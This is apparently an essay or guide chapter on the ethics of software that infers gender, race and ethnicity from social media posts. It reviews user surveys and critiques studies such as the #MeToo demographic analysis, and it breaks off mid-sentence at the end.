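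A label that influences what people are shown can affect them even if they never see the label. In Lutz and Aragon's survey of 59 TikTok users, 91.5% saw videos in Spanish in their feeds. Yet 22% of respondents had Hispanic heritage and were not fully comfortable in Spanish, and another 7% had no Hispanic heritage, with roots in places such as Brazil and Jamaica. Only two of the 19 interviewees remembered TikTok asking whether they knew Spanish.

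This is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. The survey included only people who already saw Latinx content, and 86% of them said their feed made them happy. All 19 interviewees deliberately encouraged TikTok to show them such content. The study also doesn't show that TikTok labelled anyone by ethnicity. Their feeds could have reflected their location, their friends or the videos they watched. The harm is clearest for people who want to leave a category and can't find out how.

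Advertising experiments suggest that people object less to being targeted by gender when they can see a reason for it. UCLA Anderson Review's *Ads Using Personalized Tracking Raised Privacy Concerns. The Substitute Isn't Problem-Free* describes a Facebook test in which more than 135,000 women saw an advertisement for hard seltzer. When the text began "You're a woman", 0.86% clicked, compared with 1.39% for a neutral version. In a later test, the advertisement mentioned nutrients relevant to women, and the difference disappeared. Clicks are a crude measure of whether people feel respected, but the results suggest that being labelled by gender for no clear reason puts people off.

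### Keyes's argument, and how far it extends beyond faces

Keyes examined 58 papers, published between 1995 and 2017, about software that assigns gender from photographs or videos. About 95% treated gender as having only two categories, 72% as something that can't change and 60% as something visible in the body. Many of the remaining papers didn't discuss the point. In one paper, the researchers looked at a picture tagged as female and suspected that it showed a man in a wig. They did not mention that the person might be a trans woman.

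Keyes considers a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms", because being trans means that one's own knowledge of one's gender outweighs what others assigned. Adding transgender people's faces to the training data would not resolve this objection, since the software would still decide people's gender for them.

Parts of this argument also apply to names and text:

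- **Two categories.** Most name-based tools share this assumption. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) gave each first name the gender of most people who bear it. The median user's name was 99.6% associated with one gender, which sounds reassuring, but a list with two categories can't reveal how many users are non-binary. LLMs don't need this restriction, since a prompt can offer "non-binary" and "unknown".
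- **A fixed gender.** This applies less. Someone who changes their display name or pronouns may get a new label the next time the software runs. Old labels can survive in stored files, however, and old posts still count as evidence.
- **A gender visible in the body.** Names and words are not bodies, but this assumption can return through the test data. *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* (2016) tested name-based methods against labels that paid workers had given to profile pictures. The dataset kept a label only if three workers agreed, which left 12,681 of 50,000 users. The name-based methods therefore scored well if they matched how people looked to strangers.
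- **A gender assigned by others.** This applies fully to any software that infers gender, whatever evidence it uses.

Text-based studies can also build in stereotypes about how men and women write. *Is Japanese gendered language used on Twitter?* (2020) examined sentence endings and pronouns associated with men or women. Coders read the timelines of 4,000 accounts to decide each owner's gender, and could see these features in the posts. If the coders relied on them, the labels would be partly based on the link between language and gender that the study set out to test. The researchers also collected 471 accounts whose owners' gender was known, which gave them a safer comparison.

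Keyes recommends asking people or using what they state about themselves. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (2023) used the pronouns that 2,066,165 Twitter users listed in their profiles, and its coding allowed for combinations such as "she/they". Pronouns are only a proxy for gender, according to the study. Using what people state is more respectful than guessing, but it leaves out everyone who states nothing.

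The argument is weaker when a study is about perceived identity, but the team should then call the label "perceived gender" and not report it as the writers' own gender.

### Engelmann and colleagues on justification and control

Keyes's argument is about gender, while Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues (2022) consider everything a platform infers. *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts* begins with three philosophers' accounts of what it takes to be a person. Harry Frankfurt holds that people can judge their own desires, as when someone who likes meat wants to stop wanting it. Charles Taylor adds that people learn to make such judgements by talking with others. Marya Schechtman holds that people turn the events of their lives into a story, which others can challenge if it makes no sense.

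Engelmann and colleagues find that these accounts share two requirements. People must be able to give reasons for how they understand themselves (justification) and to shape and revise that understanding (control). A platform's profile allows little of either. The platform turns clicks, contacts and posts into declarations such as "liberal" or "interested in moving abroad", and it alone decides how much evidence is enough and when old evidence expires. If a platform labelled nightheron "female", he could easily explain the mistake but would have nowhere to do so.

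Nobody controls what other people think of them, and Taylor and Schechtman even treat other people's views as part of how a person forms an identity. So a lack of control can't be the whole objection. The stronger complaint is that people can't learn the reasons behind a hidden profile or argue against it, as they could with a friend who got them wrong.

Engelmann and colleagues also identify two trade-offs. Keeping a profile accurate as people change requires a constant supply of personal data. Showing people their profiles lets them contest the contents, but might lead them to adopt the platform's view of them.

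A survey of 368 social media users, nearly all living in the United States, tested both points in July and August 2021. Participants read about an imaginary platform that drew conclusions from their data and stored those conclusions in a profile, then rated statements on a seven-point scale.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
| --- | --- |
| The platform can draw correct conclusions about me | 78.2% |
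| Its algorithms can accurately reflect who I am | 51.1% |
| My profile tells an accurate story of my life since I joined | 37.9% |
| The platform can tell my private self from my social self online | 35.5% |
| The platform should make sure my profile is accurate | 72.4% |
| It should collect as much data as possible to do so | 17.9% |
| I want to know what it has concluded about me | 90.1% |
| It should let me see my profile | 96.6% |
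| It should let me correct errors | 90.2% |
| I am motivated to change wrong conclusions | 60.2% |
| Correcting and maintaining my profile would be too tedious | 37.8% |
| A wrong conclusion would upset me | 57.3% |
| I would compare my profile with who I think I am | 84.1% |
| Seeing it would make me re-evaluate who I am | 21.5% |

Participants trusted the platform most on their interests (89.9%), past purchases (81.3%) and politics (80.5%), and less on religion (59.5%). Few expected the profile to make them reconsider their politics (11.5%) or religion (9.2%). Asked whether its conclusions would mean anything to them, 47.3% said yes and 35.6% said no. Only 36.6% thought an unfamiliar interest in their profile would become a real one.

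The survey strongly supports letting people see and correct their profiles, but gives much less support to the idea that they would actually correct them. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that participants had no clear motivation to manage their profiles. That is fair, since participants were split on whether doing so would be tedious, although 60% said they would be motivated to fix mistakes. A right to correct is still worth having even if few people use it, but a team shouldn't assume that users will correct its errors.

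The survey provides little direct evidence about inferred gender or race. In the imaginary scenario, users gave the platform their gender themselves, and no question mentioned race. It's also easy to agree that a platform should be more transparent when agreeing has no consequences. The participants never saw a real profile, so their predictions about how they would react could be wrong.

Some experiments suggest that people underestimate the influence of such labels. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, found that an advertisement can act as a label when people know that it reflects their online behaviour. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the web and then saw the same advertisement for a "sophisticated" restaurant. Those told that it was based on their browsing were more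 likely than the others to say that it suggested they had sophisticated tastes, and more likely to want a coupon. Telling students that the advertisement was based on demographics such as gender and age did not make them want the coupon more. In another experiment, advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors.

*Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020), an experiment with 120 people, found some support for the idea that unflattering personalised advertisements temporarily change how people see themselves. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants compared an AI's ratings of their personality with their own, and in 99 of 411 comparisons they settled on a rating in between.

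These studies cast doubt on participants' confidence that a profile would not affect them, at least for tastes and personality. People's views of their own gender and ethnicity are probably harder to influence, because most people hold them firmly and would dismiss a wrong label as implausible. Someone who is questioning their gender may be more open to suggestion, but none of these experiments tested that.

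### Hidden labels and group totals

The advertising experiments partly support the defence that a label nobody sees does no harm, since a label can hardly change how people see themselves if they don't know about it. But a platform can use a hidden label to choose what someone sees, and secrecy then makes the harm worse because the person can't object. The defence is much stronger for a label that software assigns, counts and deletes before anyone reads it. The person still had no say, which is a real objection but a fairly small one if the purpose is good.

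Reporting only group statistics avoids most of the harm that comes from labelling a particular person, but decisions based on those statistics still affect individuals. If software sorts 10,000 users into men and women, and 200 of them are non-binary, the reported number of non-binary users is zero. A platform that relied on this figure would see no reason to add a third option to its sign-up form.

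Accurate totals can also lead to bad treatment of individuals. Most people in Lutz and Aragon's survey were comfortable in Spanish, but a platform that therefore sent Spanish videos to every Latinx user could be wrong about nearly three in ten of them. It would do better to ask each user which languages they want.

### Speech that people withhold

People who know that software may label them might also stop posting things that could reveal their gender, race or ethnicity. Nightheron could stop posting the recipes in Spanish or mentioning his husband. Because he doesn't know which posts the software would use, he might give up some that it would ignore. He would then be presenting himself differently even if no software ever labelled him.

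There is more advocacy than measurement on this point. In *Stop the Chill* (October 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to bar federally funded law enforcement agencies from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' posts. The group warns that people who feel watched "may be less inclined" to publish critical opinions. It cites real examples of surveillance, including a 2025 request by US immigration authorities for tools to monitor sentiment on social media. But it offers no measurements of its own, and its concern is the policing of opinions, not the inference of gender, race or ethnicity. Fear of the police is also likely to silence people more than a university study counting Hispanic nurses would.

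*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes earlier studies in which users believed that TikTok suppressed posts because of their creators' race, ethnicity or LGBTQ+ identity. Such beliefs, true or not, shape how people use the platform. But this evidence doesn't show how many posts people withhold because software might infer their gender or race.

None of these works measures how much people withhold when they expect software to infer their ethnicity. A team could estimate this by recruiting volunteers, telling a random half that software will infer their ethnicity from their posts, and comparing what the two halves post over the next month. Until someone does this, a reviewer should treat withheld speech as a plausible harm of unknown size. The harm is probably larger when the police or an employer makes the inference.

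### Grading a project

A reviewer can use these questions to judge a project's effect on autonomy.

| Question | Small effect | Moderate effect | Large effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the person state this identity? | Yes, for an audience like this one | No, and the reason is unclear | No, and they seem to have hidden it |
| Do the categories fit them? | They chose their own | Software chose, but could give several answers or "unknown" | Software had to choose one from a short list |
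| What happens to them because of the label? | Nothing beyond being counted | It changes what they are shown | It changes what others learn about them or what they are offered |
| Can they see, correct and refuse the label? | All three | Only some of these | None of these |
| What if they change how they identify? | The team has deleted the label or asks again | The label changes with new posts | The old label stays on file |

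The third question matters most, and a large effect there should determine the grade. In the study of burnout among Hispanic nurses, the team would infer something that nightheron left out, and he could not refuse. But if the team only counts the labels and then deletes them, the overall effect on him is small. A platform that picks the language of his feed by inferred ethnicity has a moderate effect, which it could mostly remove by letting him choose the language.

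If a hospital used software to label its staff's social media accounts by gender, race or ethnicity, the effect on how staff present themselves would be large. Letting them correct their labels wouldn't help, because it would only give the hospital a more accurate list.

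## What users have said about being classified

A reviewer judging how a project affects people has to guess what they would mind. A few research teams have asked people directly, but most of these studies are small, and several are about face recognition or quoting posts rather than inferring gender or ethnicity from what people write. Later papers sometimes overstate what these studies found.

### Thirteen transgender people on gender recognition

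For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham held phone interviews with 13 transgender people (a term they use to include non-binary people) about software that recognises gender from images, video or sound. Three of the participants were technology developers or researchers. The interviewers described uses in marketing, security and robotics, and asked participants to imagine the software getting their gender right or wrong, but no software labelled them during the study.

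All 13 seriously doubted the assumptions behind such software. Several said that gender is internal and that no set of outward features reveals it, so adding categories would not help. Others said that appearance can change with make-up, hormones or surgery, which not everyone can get. One man pointed out that people often accuse trans people of "catfishing", or luring others with a false online persona. He feared that the software would flag them as frauds.

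Seven participants thought it would be worse to be misgendered by a machine than by a person, three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven said they could correct a person but perhaps not a program, or that a computer's judgment would seem more objective. One participant who took it more lightly said she would think, "Oh, this machine is stupid."

These numbers can't show how common each view is. Even if the 13 had been a random sample of transgender people, the share who think a machine's mistake is worse could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. Yet a 2021 paper about Twitter by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cites the interviews as suggesting that "many individuals" find automatic misgendering more harmful.

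Four participants objected that the software gives people no chance to consent. All 13 feared that someone would use it to discriminate. They imagined it outing people at work, keeping them out of the right toilets or helping a government exclude them from jobs. None could think of a benefit to users, although one of the technologists hoped that a well-designed version could be "empowering".

Participants also distrusted systems whose workings were hidden. According to Hamidi and colleagues, participants did not expect to know every detail, but wanted enough information to be sure that a system would not compromise their autonomy or privacy. One said that a form offering only "male" and "female" made him doubt the rest of a service. The researchers did not test whether better information would increase trust.

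Participants mentioned social media only in passing. Five said that technology, especially online spaces, gave them more control over how others saw them. One had angled his jaw in photographs to look more masculine. Another found Facebook's automatic face tagging "creepy". Hamidi and colleagues report no comments on software that infers gender from written posts, or on researchers who publish only totals.

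Some of the objections, such as those about consent and being outed, still apply to written posts. But the scenarios all involved systems that act on a particular person, so the interviews are weak evidence that trans people oppose a study that counts labels and then deletes them.

### X's labels and where it keeps them

The largest survey of people's reactions to an actual label concerns X, which infers a gender for users who have not specified one. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) explain in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* that users can find this label on X's website by clicking "More", "Settings and Privacy", "Your Account" and "Account Information", and then entering their password. They found no way to see it in the mobile app.

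They suspect that X buried the setting on purpose. The password is weak evidence of this, since passwords also normally keep other people from reading someone's account details, but that purpose doesn't explain the gap in the app. In 2020, when Inverse covered the feature, users who found the setting could at least change it. Twitter had labelled the article's non-binary writer female, and it let users choose male or female or enter their own term.

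For their pilot study in May 2020, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recruited people through Twitter for four days and asked them to look up the gender label Twitter had given them. The label was wrong for 21 of the 109 who responded, or 19%. Sixteen participants had given Twitter their gender and most of the others didn't know whether they had, so this isn't quite an error rate for Twitter's software.

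Twitter's gender label was wrong for 8% of straight men (2 of 25), 16% of straight women (6 of 37) and 25% of gay men (6 of 24). It was wrong for three of the four non-binary participants, though the published table gives this as 100%. The researchers had predicted that Twitter would misgender gay men more often than straight men, and considered this confirmed. But if there were no real difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. LGBTQ+ people also seem to have been overrepresented, perhaps because the subject interested them, so the overall error rate of 19% doesn't apply to Twitter users in general.

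The 2025 paper has a much larger sample. In November 2023, the team recruited X users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The number of participants is 1,523 in the abstract but 1,553 in the methods section. About 61% were from Europe and 28% from Africa, and their average age was 31. A companion paper on error rates, *Misgendering algorithms* (2026), uses the same survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

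The error rates below are for the roughly 720 participants who did not report choosing a gender when they joined X.

| Group | People | Wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female by sex | 367 | 13% |
| Male by sex | 355 | 7% |
| Straight | 457 | 5% |
| Not straight | 265 | 18% |
| Cisgender | 637 | 6% |
| Not cisgender | 86 | 40% |

Overall, X had mislabelled about 10% of these users. Some of the published counts are inconsistent. For example, the error rate for LGBTQ+ users as a whole could be 15% or 19%, depending on the figures used.

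The groups overlap, so Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues used logistic regression to separate their effects. When they looked at one factor at a time, female participants' odds of a correct label were half those of male participants. The odds were 72% lower for people who weren't straight than for straight people, and 90% lower for people who did not conform to cisgender norms than for those who did. In a model with all three factors, only not conforming to cisgender norms was still statistically significant, with odds 86% lower.

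The survey is strong evidence that X mislabels people who don't fit its two categories. The evidence that it mislabels women more often than men is weaker than the abstract suggests. When the researchers left out people who identified as neither men nor women, the label was wrong for 8% of women and 4% of men, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

### How X users felt about the labels

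Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues asked all participants whether Twitter should assume their gender. About a quarter were neutral. Of the rest, 74% disagreed, including 32% who disagreed strongly.

They also asked how people felt about not being able to remove gender from Twitter. Three researchers converted the written answers to a seven-point scale, but did not calculate how often they agreed with one another. Of the non-neutral answers, 78% were negative. Small differences in wording separated indifference from approval: the researchers coded "I don't mind it" as neutral and "I'm fine with it" as slightly positive.

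The paper reports that 3.9% of users were neutral on this second question, which is probably a mistake. The published figures for strong, moderate and slight opinions fit the rest of the results only if 3.9% had strong opinions and 31% were neutral. Quoting 3.9% as the neutral share would make users seem much less indifferent than they were.

To find out who objected most, the researchers used a proportional odds model, a form of regression for ordered answers:

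log(P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)) = aₖ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Y is a person's answer, k is a point on the scale and aₖ is a starting value for that point. Each x is a characteristic, such as having a wrong label, and each b measures how that characteristic shifts the answers. The model assumes the shift is the same at every point on the scale. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio, and a ratio below 1 means less favourable answers.

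Compared with other users, misgendered users had an odds ratio of 0.63 on whether Twitter should assume gender and 0.32 on being unable to remove it. If half of the other users answered at or above some point on the scale, the model would predict that 39% of misgendered users did so on the first question and 24% on the second. The true odds ratio for the first question could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.96.

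Women were also less favourable than men to X assuming gender (0.53), but not on the second question. People who weren't straight were less favourable on both questions (0.79 and 0.59), though the first difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People who used X more were less likely to be neutral, but no more likely to be for or against.

The team concludes that users' learning that their label is wrong leads to aversion. That is plausible, but the survey measured both at the same time, and the model did not include gender identity or expression. Nearly half of the misgendered users did not conform to cisgender norms, and they may have disliked X's policy before they saw their label.

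Many of the written answers were about other people. One participant who was not transgender said the label didn't bother them but could be quite harmful to a trans person. Others mentioned privacy ("Seems like profiling") or were surprised that X had labelled them at all. One user whom X had labelled male wondered whether this was because they posted mainly about research and politics, and found it almost sexist. People with a correct label mostly said they were fine with it.

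### Seventeen people in China on what videos reveal

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Through Their Eyes*, interviewed nine men and eight women in China about AI models that analyse videos on social media. They recruited participants through online posters, and most were students. Thirteen of the 17 said the models could infer basic facts such as age and gender, and those who discussed gender thought it was easy to infer.

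Participants worried about other things more than gender. Fourteen talked about models inferring places and activities, and eight feared that someone could use a model to identify and harass people. One worried that men would send harassing messages if they worked out that they lived in the same city. So even people who don't mind a gender label may object to what someone could do by combining it with a location.

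One participant feared being mislabelled by ethnicity and religion. A video filmed near Batu Caves, a religious site in Malaysia, might lead a model to "identify me as a local Indian who likes Buddhism". The participant expected this to affect recommendations and perhaps other people's opinions. But the same person described hiding details so that a model would misidentify a landmark, and said that the wrong answer "protected my privacy". So people may want software to be accurate about some things and wrong about others.

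Ten of the 17 participants limited what they filmed or posted, or who could see it, and seven blurred or removed details. One said privacy was an important reason for not becoming a content creator. These interviews are some evidence that people withhold posts because of what software might infer, but the examples mostly concern faces, homes and landmarks, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much people withheld. Some participants doubted that their precautions worked, and two valued them mainly for psychological comfort.

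### Surveys on research with public posts

Other researchers have asked people how they feel about studies of their posts, which is the more relevant question for an academic project. *Users' View of Ethics in Social Media Research* (Williams, Burnap and colleagues, 2017) draws on two British projects. More than four in five users expected researchers to ask for consent before publishing their tweets, and nine in ten expected anonymity.

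Both figures concern publication, so they are better evidence about quoting people than about labelling them.

Williams and colleagues also describe a 2015 survey by Evans, Ginnis and Bartlett on research by governments and companies. 60% of respondents knew that a platform's terms could allow it to share their data with third parties, and 60% thought it should not do so for research. Respondents were less opposed when they were offered anonymity and the research used only public data. Most did not think agreeing to a platform's terms amounted to consent.

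In the United States, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 people with public Twitter accounts, whom they recruited in July 2016 through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 61% had not known that researchers used tweets. According to the University of Kentucky, most thought that researchers should ask permission and wrongly believed that Twitter's terms required it. The survey also reached 100 people with protected main accounts, which only approved followers could read. These people were less favourable to research and are not included in the main results.

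The introduction's wording may have influenced the answers. Before giving their views, participants read that researchers study how people communicate or try to predict the stock market, and that the people whose tweets they use are mostly "never told". That phrase could easily make research sound secretive. But the introduction did not mention that researchers might guess a writer's gender or race, and mentioning this could have made participants more wary.

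### Why the findings seem to conflict

*Privacy in Public* (2023), a commentary on research ethics, cites Fiesler and Proferes, among others, as suggesting that users are "generally uncomfortable with undeclared research uses" of their data. Another reviewer could also be accurate in reporting that users are mostly unconcerned, because users' answers depend heavily on what researchers ask.

A survey that doesn't mention inference can't show whether people accept it. People told only that researchers study public posts may imagine someone counting mentions of flu. They might answer quite differently if they knew that software would read their posts to guess whether they were Black or gay. Conversely, someone who dislikes the idea of a platform assuming their gender may not mind a researcher estimating how many women post about flu.

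Users' views also depend on the purpose of the classification. In a 2016 study of using Twitter to monitor depression, Mikal, Hurst and Conway found that users were much more comfortable with monitoring whole populations than with assessing individuals. The people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed imagined security cameras and robots classifying a particular person on sight, so their hostility doesn't necessarily conflict with the relative calm of people asked about public health statistics.

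People also care about who is doing the inferring. One of the transgender interviewees feared what the US government of the time would do with gender recognition. Some of the Chinese participants trusted companies they considered reputable or that promised to protect privacy. Fiesler and Proferes likewise found that acceptance depended on who the researchers were and what they were studying. A university can't assume that people who distrust X will also distrust its own project, or that they won't.

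Averages can also hide the people who object most. In the 2025 survey of X users, the misgendered people in the table made up less than 5% of all participants. If all of them had objected and nobody else had, more than 95% of participants would still have had no objection. That figure would be a poor defence of the software, because every objection would have come from someone it misgendered.

### The thin evidence on race and ethnicity

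Few of these answers concern race or ethnicity. The X surveys asked about reactions to inferred gender only, and Engelmann and colleagues did not ask their participants about inferred race. Three of the people whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed said that bias in software extends to race. One thought that gender recognition might work badly across racial groups, and another disliked photo filters that made faces look more European. The third, a technologist, said that the industry is still mostly White and male, and asked what kind of people the software's predictions were based on. These complaints are about software designed mainly around White people, not about being given a racial label. One person's fear of being mislabelled "a local Indian" comes closer to that objection.

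The findings on gender may not apply to race or ethnicity. Some people may find a racial label more threatening because they expect the police or an employer to misuse it. Others may welcome one in a study of discrimination that would otherwise overlook them. People may also object to being sorted into a single category, or to a category from another country's census. A team that plans to infer ethnicity therefore has to ask the people concerned rather than rely on surveys about gender.

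### Consulting the people a project will label

The team studying burnout among Hispanic nurses wants to know whether nurses would accept software that infers their ethnicity from their posts. The team should begin with interviews. If one in five nurses would raise a particular concern, interviewing 13 randomly chosen nurses gives about a 95% chance of hearing it at least once (1 − 0.8¹³). The interviews can't show how many nurses share the concern, so the team should follow them with a survey if it needs to know that.

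The team should make sure to include the people whom the software is most likely to get wrong:

- Black Hispanic nurses like nightheron, whom it may count as Hispanic only.
- Nurses who post in Spanish but aren't Hispanic.
- Hispanic nurses who rarely mention anything connected with their ethnicity.
- Nurses who leave their ethnicity off their profiles on purpose.

A general sample will contain too few transgender users. In the 2025 survey of X users, only 0.7% of participants, about 11 people, identified as transgender.

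Finding these nurses by running the software and contacting those it labels would be a mistake, because it would classify them before they had given permission. The team can advertise through nurses' associations and let people describe themselves. It should pay participants and avoid recruiting only on X or only among people who already care about the subject. The nurses who most distrust researchers will probably still stay away, so the approval rate among those who take part is likely to be too high.

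Participants need to see something concrete, such as a few invented profiles, the label the software gives each one and the posts that probably led to it. The team should also show them the error table, the exact categories, who could see the labels and when it would delete them. Reactions to an imagined mistake may differ from reactions to a real one. In *Decoding faces*, Beretta, Voto and Rozera came closer to a real mistake by using a gender recognition system to simulate misgendering in an online survey. A team that wants to show people their own labels should warn them first, let them decline and delete the labels afterwards.

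The questions should describe the project as it will actually run. General questions mostly measure general attitudes.

| Too vague | More useful |
| --- | --- |
| Do you mind if researchers use public posts? | Would you mind if a program guessed from your posts whether you are Hispanic? |
| Do you trust researchers? | Would your answer change if a hospital paid for the study or received the results? |
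| Are occasional errors acceptable? | The program would miss 20 of every 100 Hispanic nurses. Is that good enough for this purpose? |
| Is it all right to analyse groups? | Would you mind being counted if we deleted your label afterwards? What if we kept it? |
| Should people be able to opt out? | Would you opt out? How could we reach you to offer you the choice? |

The team should also ask whether people would rather state their ethnicity themselves. If most would, and enough of them would actually answer, the software is unnecessary. An open question about what could go wrong would also help, because nurses may know things about their workplaces that the researchers don't. In a survey, the team could give half the participants a description that mentions inference and half one that doesn't. The difference in approval between the two groups would show how much of it depends on leaving inference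 out.

The team should write down which answers would make it change or abandon the plan before it sees any, and then look at each group's answers separately. Suppose 100 nurses take part and 87 approve, but eight of the ten Black Hispanic nurses object because the software would count them only as Hispanic. The team should still address their objection, despite the 87% approval. It could let the software assign more than one category, if it can do so accurately, or survey Black Hispanic nurses instead. If it can do neither, it should not report findings about Black Hispanic nurses. The nurses who approve also cannot consent for those who object, or for the thousands whom nobody asked.

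## Whether disclosing methods and limits reduces distrust

Researchers who can't ask everyone they label for consent can still disclose their methods. Mueller, Wood-Doughty and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism*, hoped that doing so would make people more comfortable with the inference. They studied the first year of #MeToo on Twitter, when people used the hashtag to speak out about sexual harassment and violence. The activist Tarana Burke had started Me Too offline in 2006, with a focus on Black women in poor communities, and critics said the online movement pushed women of colour aside.

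To find out who was taking part, the researchers collected 660,237 tweets by 256,650 users. Software assigned most of the users a gender, and a race or ethnicity where two programs agreed. The researchers write that social media users are worried about their autonomy and "suggest that increased transparency may help mediate a lack of trust". The researchers hope that their "upfront transparency", together with precautions such as editing the tweets they quote, will ease concerns about their use of this software.

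### A hope the study did not test

The only source cited for what users suggest is a study by Hamidi and colleagues, who interviewed 13 transgender people about a different technology, gender recognition from images, video or sound. The interviewees wanted enough information to rule out a threat to their autonomy or privacy. This is weaker than the claim attributed to them, because someone who learns that a system does threaten their autonomy will presumably trust it less.

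Mueller and colleagues did not ask any of the 256,650 users how they felt about the inference, with or without the disclosure. They say they hope disclosure will reduce distrust, which is fair, but a later team can't cite the paper as evidence that it does. Most of the users probably never saw the disclosure. The tweets came from a feed of about 1% of all public tweets, so someone who had used the hashtag once had roughly a one in a hundred chance of being in the data, and no way to find out whether they were.

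### Checking the disclosure against its own numbers

The disclosure is better than most. The researchers name their programs, describe the training data and admit that the software has no category for non-binary or multiracial people. They also state that none of them is a woman of colour. Before presenting results, they discuss the software's limits and write that although they miss some posts by people of colour, they are "reasonably sure that our label is correct" when they find them.

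The error rates in the methods section don't support this. They come from a test on Twitter users who had reported their own race or ethnicity, in data from Wood-Doughty and colleagues. The last column below applies the precision from that test to the number of users who received each label.

| Label | Users given it | Precision | Recall | Labels expected to be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
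| White | 99,601 | 93.3% | 87.3% | 6,700 |
| Black | 42,164 | 50.8% | 81.3% | 20,700 |
| Asian | 16,422 | 20.0% | 32.4% | 13,100 |
| Hispanic | 8,781 | 52.2% | 19.4% | 4,200 |
| All | 166,968 | | | 44,800 |

About 27% of all the race and ethnicity labels would be wrong, including 57% of the "Black", "Asian" and "Hispanic" labels.

This calculation assumes that precision was the same among #MeToo users as among the test users, which may not be true, because precision depends on how common a group is. For gender, the researchers report precision of 90.9% for women and 71.4% for men, with recall of about 83% for both, which is possible only if about two-thirds of the test users were women. The gender labels, corrected for errors, imply that roughly 55% of the #MeToo users were women. If so, the label "man" would be right about 81% of the time rather than 71.4%, and "woman" about 86% rather than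 90.9%.

Many of the users labeled Asian in the #MeToo data were very likely mislabeled, though. Even if the odds that a user was Asian were four times as high there as in the test data, with the same error rates, precision would rise only from 20% to 50%, and half of those labels would still be wrong.

Mueller and colleagues say that they are inferring "perceived" identity, and they suspect that the software makes mistakes similar to a human reader's. If so, 20% would understate how often the label "Asian" matches what readers perceive. But they did not compare the labels with readers' judgements, and the criticism that prompted the study was about women of colour themselves, not about users perceived as women of colour.

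Other parts of the disclosure also give too favourable a picture:

- The researchers say that they favoured precision over recall. For Black and Asian users, recall is the higher of the two.
- They warn that the software probably missed some users of colour, but not that it probably added others. If both precision and recall carried over, the data would contain about 26,300 Black users, not 42,164, and about 23,600 Hispanic users, not 8,781.
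- The abstract doesn't mention that software assigned the identities, and the limitations section doesn't repeat the error rates.
- The numbers of women, men and users of unknown gender add up to 264,325, which is 7,675 more than the total number of users.

The labels also appear beside individual tweets. Mueller and colleagues print edited tweets under descriptions such as "Asian Male Author", although in their own test the label "Asian" was right only about one time in five. One tweet whose writer claims to be both Puerto Rican and Black appears under "Hispanic Female Author". The writer may have been expressing solidarity, but if she meant it literally, the label leaves out half of what she said about herself, as it would for nightheron.

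One of the two programs used to infer race relied on the words in each user's latest 200 tweets, and the study then compared the topics that each group tweeted about. If the program had learned to associate writing about racism with Black users, it would tend to label people who wrote about racism as Black, which would make racism look like a distinctive topic for Black users. Racism was the most distinctive topic for both Black women and Black men. This may well be a real difference, but the disclosure should have included the possibility that the method produced part of it.

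The main finding, that White women tweeted the most per person, probably holds, because the label "White" was mostly right and random errors tend to shrink differences between groups. The findings about Asian users are much weaker. The study reports that "rape culture" was especially distinctive of their tweets, but most of the users whose tweets produced that result may not have been Asian.

All these figures come from the preprint that Mueller and colleagues posted in October 2020, so they may differ from those in the final version.

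### What a full disclosure contains

These gaps show what a disclosure needs to cover. The table compares a full disclosure with what the #MeToo study provides.

| Question | What to state | The #MeToo study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom did the team label, and did it ask them? | Number of people, source of the posts, whether anyone consented | Gives the number and source, and says the tweets were public |
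| Why did it need the labels? | The result that depends on them | Yes |
| How did it make them? | Software, version, date, evidence used, any outside company involved | Mostly |
| How often are they wrong? | Precision and recall for each group, beside the results that rely on them | In the methods section only |
| Whom do the categories leave out? | Each group the software can't label | Yes |
| Could the method create the result? | Any overlap between the evidence for the label and the thing measured | No |
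| What happened to the labels? | Who saw them, when the team deleted them, whether it printed any | Describes precautions for quotations, but gives no deletion date |
| What can people do? | A contact, and a way to opt out | No |

The question about outside companies matters most when the posts are sensitive. The earlier *The #MeToo Movement in the United States* (Modrek and Chakalov, 2019) analysed the first week of #MeToo tweets, in which many people revealed that someone had assaulted them. According to Mueller and colleagues, the study used commercial marketing software to infer gender and race. If a team sends usernames to a marketing company, those users would surely want to know.

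Some disclosures give much less detail. *I Been Taking Adderall Mixing it With Lean* used software to find 3,209 Black Twitter users who had posted about taking prescription stimulants without a prescription. It describes the software as having "high levels of predictive accuracy" for gender and race, but cites two other works instead of giving a number. "High" could mean 95% or 75%, so readers have to consult those works to judge how likely it is that the tweets came from Black users.

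Error rates are easier to understand as numbers of people. "Precision was 20.0%" means little to most users, but "of every 100 people we labelled Asian, about 80 were not" is hard to misread. Few users will read a full error table, so the team should publish a short statement for the people it labelled, with a link to the details. For the invented study of burnout among Hispanic nurses, it could read:

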